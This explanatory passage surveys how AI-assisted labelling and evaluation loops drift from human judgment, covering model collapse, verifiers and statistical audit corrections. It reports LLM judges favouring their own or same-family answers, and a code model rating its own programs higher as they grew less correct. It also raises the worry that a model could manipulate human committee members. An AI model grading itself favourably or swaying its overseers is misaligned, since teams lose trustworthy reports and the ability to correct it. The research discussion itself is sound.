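The most closely related judge is the model itself, which can favour its own answers when it grades them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used news summaries to link this self-preference to models' ability to recognise their own text. Dietz and colleagues describe a case of this in practice at Valence, which provides AI coaching for workplaces. Valence found that a model judge overestimated how effective the coaching was. It now uses separate models to write and to score, and calibrates the scores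 against human labels.

A judge that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a "gold" judgment of an answer's quality from the score the judge gives itself. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models favoured themselves more, largely because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference remained mainly on questions the judge had itself answered badly.

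Even that remainder may not be favouritism. A question the judge got wrong is probably one it finds hard, so it might misjudge anybody's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. For each question on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, they replaced it with a different model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. They defined self-preference as the difference

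$$P(\text{judge picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's worse answer})$$

Suppose a judge's answers are better than a rival's on 60 of 100 questions and worse on 40. It votes for itself 70 times, on 54 of the 60 and 16 of the 40. When researchers replace its answers to the 40 with another model's poor answers, it votes for those 14 times. Of the original 70 votes, 54 were correct, 14 were mistakes it would have made about another model too, and two are evidence of self-preference.

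Roytburg and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated experiments from four earlier studies. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In the news-summary experiments the effect reversed, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' weaker summaries. However, the labels for which summaries were weaker came from GPT-5, so they are less reliable than the answers to a mathematics problem.

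For some models, the effect was much larger than the average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answer over a correct one 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than it picked other models' wrong answers. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the difference was 19.3 points. These figures come from only 58 questions for Llama and 50 for Qwen, but larger models also tended to show more self-preference in the earlier studies.

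A judge that answered a question wrongly may favour the same wrong answer whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise, so agreement with the answer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The control could also hide some bias, because any favouritism toward the judge's whole family would cancel out if some of the substitutes came from that family.

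Findings differ on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. With the added control, Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more.

### Keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured favouritism between models of the same family. Judges from four families of open-weight models compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts. The answers came from all four families, and each pair was presented in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge evaluated its own answers.

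To test whether judges favour their own family, Awuni and colleagues compared the support that the same answers received from their own family's judge and from the other three judges. A more obvious measure, how much more support a judge gives its own family than the others, mostly tracked how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference (points) | Difference by the obvious measure (points) |
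|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each raised support for their own model family by 7.6 points. The obvious measure still makes the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge almost perfectly fair, because Yi's answers were the weakest and its judge's favouritism only brought them level with the rest.

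Changing the judge controls for answer quality only if the judges detect it equally well. A Qwen judge might detect a real merit in Qwen's answers that other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues therefore added human verdicts to their statistical model, using the items on which two annotators agreed. The effect of a shared model family did not shrink. But the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 items, so differences in quality too small for them to agree on could still contribute to the effect.

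A study can separate bias from a correct preference only if it shows the same answers to related and unrelated judges and has evidence of quality from outside the models, such as a checkable solution or a human verdict. Where the related model's answer is worse, the study should also test how the judge treats an equally poor answer from an unrelated model. The leakage score compares judges on the same student answers but includes no outside measure of quality, so part of the 23.6% could be a difference in taste that some users share.

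Familiarity may explain much of the favouritism. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to each word or word fragment in their own family's answers as in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the statistical effect of a shared family fell by 61%. This fits the finding that judges favour their students without recognising them, but it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because a judge may also assign higher probability to text with qualities it favours.

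An average lift of 6.7 points can decide a close contest. Neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 were typically about one point apart, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable. The panel experiment also supports this. Panels in which a judge shared a family with one of the competitors reached a different result from a panel of one judge from each family in 18.5% of comparisons.

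## What keeps the loop tied to human judgment

Switching to a different assistant or judge changes which model's errors enter the labels. Removing errors that the models share requires information from outside those models, which can come from new independent labels, human data collected before the loop began, an external check such as a software test, or a small audited sample used to correct the model's totals.

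### New independent labels

If annotators label part of every batch independently, each round moves the model toward their own judgment, even if they copy every suggestion in the rest. Taori and Hashimoto's bound, (m + k)/m, expresses this for web data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists similar proofs for models that train on their own output, from linear regression to softmax classifiers. In all of them, mixing clean data into each round limits the damage. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the limits depend on the task, so no single proportion is safe everywhere.

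The proportion of independent labels needed also depends on how the model learns. The hidden errors in the earlier example pass review 98% of the time. If a tenth of the labels are independent and correct, the share of wrong labels on these items falls from 98% to 88%. A model that samples its answers then halves the error in about six rounds instead of 34. A model that outputs the most common label still gets all of these items wrong, because 88% is a majority. To change its answer, the team would have to make about half of the labels independent, or count each independent label about nine times in training.

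Good results on one task don't show that the next task needs fewer independent labels. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2025) had GPT-4 repeat 27 annotation tasks from 11 password-protected datasets, which the model was unlikely to have seen in training. Its labels were generally good, but their quality varied significantly between tasks, even within one dataset. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may vary less.

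The main weakness of this remedy is that the annotators' independence is hard to guarantee. Crowd workers may consult a chatbot, and experienced annotators may have adopted the model's standards.

### Keeping the old human data

Labels from before the loop began can't contain its errors. Research on model collapse gives an idea of what happens when developers discard them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how models decline over generations when they train on their predecessors' output. The models first lose rare cases, and later produce data that look little like the original and often vary much less.

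Chance alone can remove a rare phrase from the training data. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 examples, a sample of 1,000 will miss it 37% of the time. A model that learns perfectly from that sample will never produce the phrase, so it can't return in later generations. Limited model capacity and imperfect training add more errors.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and had each generation write the training data for the next. Without any original data, perplexity worsened from 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they included a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the decline was minor. But they also trained for twice as long in that condition, so the original data may not explain the whole difference. The models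 generated text with beam search, which was less stable than sampling in Taori and Hashimoto's experiments.

In practice, new data are often added to old data instead of replacing them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two policies in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories, and each model then generated a new collection of the same size. When the next model trained only on the new stories, test error rose from round to round. When it trained on all the stories so far, test error stayed level or fell. The larger dataset doesn't explain this result, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

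Accumulation also kept a model of molecular shapes roughly stable for eight rounds. It worked less well for a face generator, whose error still rose slowly and whose pictures lost details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original children's stories, so the language experiment shows that keeping the first dataset helps, but not that human authorship does.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression. Let each round add T examples with d input variables and noise of variance σ². An earlier analysis had shown that if new data replace the old, the expected test error after n rounds is

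$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

If the data accumulate, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

When the data from round i are added, they make up only 1/i of the training set, so their noise adds 1/i² as much squared error as the first round's. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times the first model's if each round's data replace the earlier data, but only 1.63 times if the data accumulate.

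This is only a partial analogue of labelling. The proof assumes random noise that averages zero, so errors from different rounds partly cancel, whereas a model's labelling errors often lean the same way every time. Suppose annotators copy every suggestion and training adds the same fresh error b in each round. With accumulated data, the error after n rounds is then

$$b\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right)$$

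This sum grows slowly but without limit. The error is 2.9b after ten rounds and 5.2b after 100, compared with 10b and 100b if the team keeps only the latest batch. If annotators resist at all (a pull below 1), the error stops growing, as in the earlier calculation.

In some ways, a labelling loop is safer than a text generator trained on its own output. The photographs or documents being labelled are usually new and real, so rare subjects keep appearing in the data even if the model mislabels them, and a person has a chance to correct each label.

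Accumulation preserves early errors and also dilutes the original human labels, which shrink to a tenth of the data after nine more batches of the same size. The team can hold the influence of these labels steady by giving them more weight, but the original labels can't show how people would label a product, a slang term or a kind of image that appeared later.

### Selection by an external check

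A model's output often includes correct answers that the model can't identify. Feng and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to calculate the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of small matrices. Its ordinary answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it ranked highest was that accurate for only 19.2%. A program that computes the eigenvalues exactly can identify the accurate candidates.

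The researchers then trained new models on the first model's ordinary answers. A model trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times as many examples as the first model had learned from, was worse than the first. Keeping only accurate answers nearly doubled accuracy. Even with a check that kept every accurate answer and a little over half of the inaccurate ones, the new model roughly matched the first.

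How good must a check be? In Feng and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, the right labels that survive it must outnumber the wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a weaker condition for reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly answers a question and earns a reward for answers that pass. Let J be the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass, and p the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Then

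$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below. A noisy check with a positive J slows learning without changing where it ends.

Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are right, and a check passes 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Six right and 36 wrong answers pass, so a classifier that learned the most common label among them would learn the wrong one. Reinforcement learning would still improve the model, because a right answer is more likely than a wrong one to earn the reward. When Rad and colleagues added artificial noise to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, its accuracy rose when right answers were more likely than wrong ones to be rewarded and fell when they were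 less likely, as predicted.

This result assumes that the model produces a right answer at least occasionally and that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. If one type of faulty program always passes the tests and correct programs pass 95% of the time, the same dynamics favour the faulty type, even if the tests catch nearly all other faults.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulates a check with a blind spot of this kind. The loop sends rejected answers for correction and retrains on them, so wrong answers that the check accepts never enter the training data. Over eight rounds, the error rate in answers that reached users fell from 33% to 25% and levelled off, while with a perfect check it fell to zero. The model itself erred only slightly more often than one retrained under the same rule with a perfect check (30.4% against 28.3%), which suggests that most of the harm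 came from errors the check let through.

When another model does the checking, its training data limit what the loop can gain. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a second model selected the most realistic tenth of the generator's output for retraining. On a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the generator reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the selecting model had learned from those same 60,000 images, so the loop was passing information from real data to the generator. With selectors trained on fewer real images, progress stopped early or reversed.

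A more capable model isn't always better at selecting training data. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries and tested different ways to choose which ones to train on. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Llama 2's selections from its own summaries produced an improved model. The best method compared each summary with a professional's, and training on the top eighth beat training on all the human summaries. But this method needed a human summary for every article, so it can't replace the work of writing them.

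A check must test the right thing as well as be independent of the model. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four code-writing models on their own programs for five rounds. Some runs had no review, some used a fixed rule, such as requiring that the code compile or limiting repetition, and some had the model score its own programs. The table shows the share of problems solved on the HumanEval+ test, using the best-performing version of each kind of review.

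| Model | Before retraining | No review | Fixed rule | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse. Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs external verification, but self-review did better than the fixed rules for three of the four models here. On another test, two models did best with no review. None of the fixed rules checked whether a program solved its task. Requiring Qwen's code to compile raised the share of training programs that ran from 33% to 90%, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. The case against self-review depends more on its trend. In the clearest example, the model scored its own programs higher as they became less correct. If a model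 comes to give everything it writes the same score, selecting by score has no effect.

Making a good check stricter can also backfire. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied linear regression with a verifier that has the true answer and accepts anything within a set distance of it. A tighter limit leaves fewer examples to learn from. If the model's answers hardly vary, the accepted examples are also mostly ones the model already got nearly right, so it learns little from them. Some randomness in the answers helps because it produces better ones for the verifier to accept. When the limit is tight enough relative to this randomness, and retraining updates the whole model, the original error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round.

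### Correcting totals with a small sample

Sometimes a team needs only an accurate total, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are helpful. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a model's labels for every item with independent labels for a small random sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(X_j)\big)$$

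Here f(X) is the model's label for an item (1 for positive, 0 for negative), Y is the independent label, N is the number of items the model labelled and n is the number of audited items. The first term is the model's total, and the second estimates the error in that total.

Suppose the model labels 82% of 10,000 replies positive. In an audited sample of 400, it labels 81% positive, while people working independently label 74% positive. The model is 7 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 82 − 7 = 75%.

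The audit alone would give an estimate of 74% with a 95% margin of error of 4.3 points. Adding the model's labels can make the estimate more precise. Suppose the model labeled 9% of the audited replies positive when people labeled them negative, and 2% negative when people labeled them positive. The combined estimate would then have a margin of 3.3 points, which would take about 690 human labels to reach without the model. But if those rates were 16% and 9%, the margin would be 4.9 points, and the team would have done better to use the audit alone.

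*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the model's contribution a weight, λ, chosen from the data. The estimate is the audit's 74% when λ = 0 and 75% when λ = 1. With the chosen λ, the estimate is essentially never less precise than the audit alone or the original method.

No choice of λ helps if the auditors saw the model's suggestions. A pull of 0.8 moves their figure from 74% to 79.6%, which shrinks the measured gap from 7 points to 1.4 and makes the estimate 80.6%. If the pull is the same in both directions, the share of replies on which people and the model disagree falls from 11% to 2.2%, and the margin of error falls to 1.6 points. The team would report a range of 79.0–82.2%, which excludes 75% and is narrower than the range from auditors who hadn't seen the suggestions.

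The audited replies must also be ones the model hasn't trained on, or it will look more accurate on them than on the rest. A team will usually want to add the audited labels to its training data, so it needs a new sample every round. If the gap between the model and the auditors grows over several rounds, say from 7 points to 9 and then 12, the model is moving away from the auditors' judgment, even if annotators who see its suggestions are approving more of them.

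The correction applies to the total, not to individual labels. The team learns that about 700 too many of the 10,000 replies have positive labels, but not which ones. If it trains the next model on those labels as they stand, the errors go back into the loop.

### When the model judges better than people

The formulas for the loop treat people's independent judgment as correct, but a model may be right more often than they are. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking test, for example, the model alone was more accurate than the majority vote of unassisted raters. If a team trained the next model on those raters' verdicts, the loop would stay tied to human judgment, but the model would get worse.

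On a question of fact, a human label is only evidence, and the loop should rely on whatever settles the question. Tests can show that a program fails, and a town's records can show when its bridge opened. But an outcome is a safe standard only if the model can't influence it. In Adam and colleagues' hospital simulations, even a death could have resulted from the model's false alarm. Outcomes can also be incomplete. A bank, for example, never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan. Where no outcome is available, specialists with time and good sources are a better standard than hurried annotators. When the specialists and the model disagree, the specialists have reason to recheck both answers.

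For questions about what users want, the users' own preferences determine the right answer. If they prefer short replies, a model that rates long ones higher is wrong. The model can still predict a user's wishes better than an annotator who has never met that user.

People disagree about how much human input this requires. One view is that people must remain the source of the labels, because something counts as a human value only if people hold it. They may express their values badly under time pressure, so developers should give them opposing arguments and time to deliberate. Values also change, and new situations raise questions that earlier labels don't cover.

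The opposing view is that human answers are unstable, so developers should look for an account of what people want that holds up despite their inconsistency. Wu's participants rarely objected when a reply they hadn't chosen was presented as their choice, and small changes in framing can alter people's conclusions. On this view, if a model could accurately predict what a careful committee would decide, convening the committee would add nothing and would give the model a chance to manipulate its members.

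The second view may turn out to be right about most routine labels. But the only direct way to test a prediction about a committee is to ask a committee that hasn't seen the prediction. A team that stopped asking could not tell when the predictions had gone wrong, especially on new kinds of question. So there is still a case for collecting some independent human labels even if models become very good at predicting people, although the number needed could be small.

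Neither view covers what to do when people's preferences have moved toward the model's. An annotator who now likes a style of answer may have learned to see its merits or just grown used to it. Labels from people who have never used the model can reveal the change, but not which preference should count.

Many labelling tasks mix the two kinds of question. An annotator choosing between an exact date for the bridge and a cautious answer judges both whether the date is right and how much doubt a reader would want to hear about. The team can check the date against the town's records and ask people only about the doubt.
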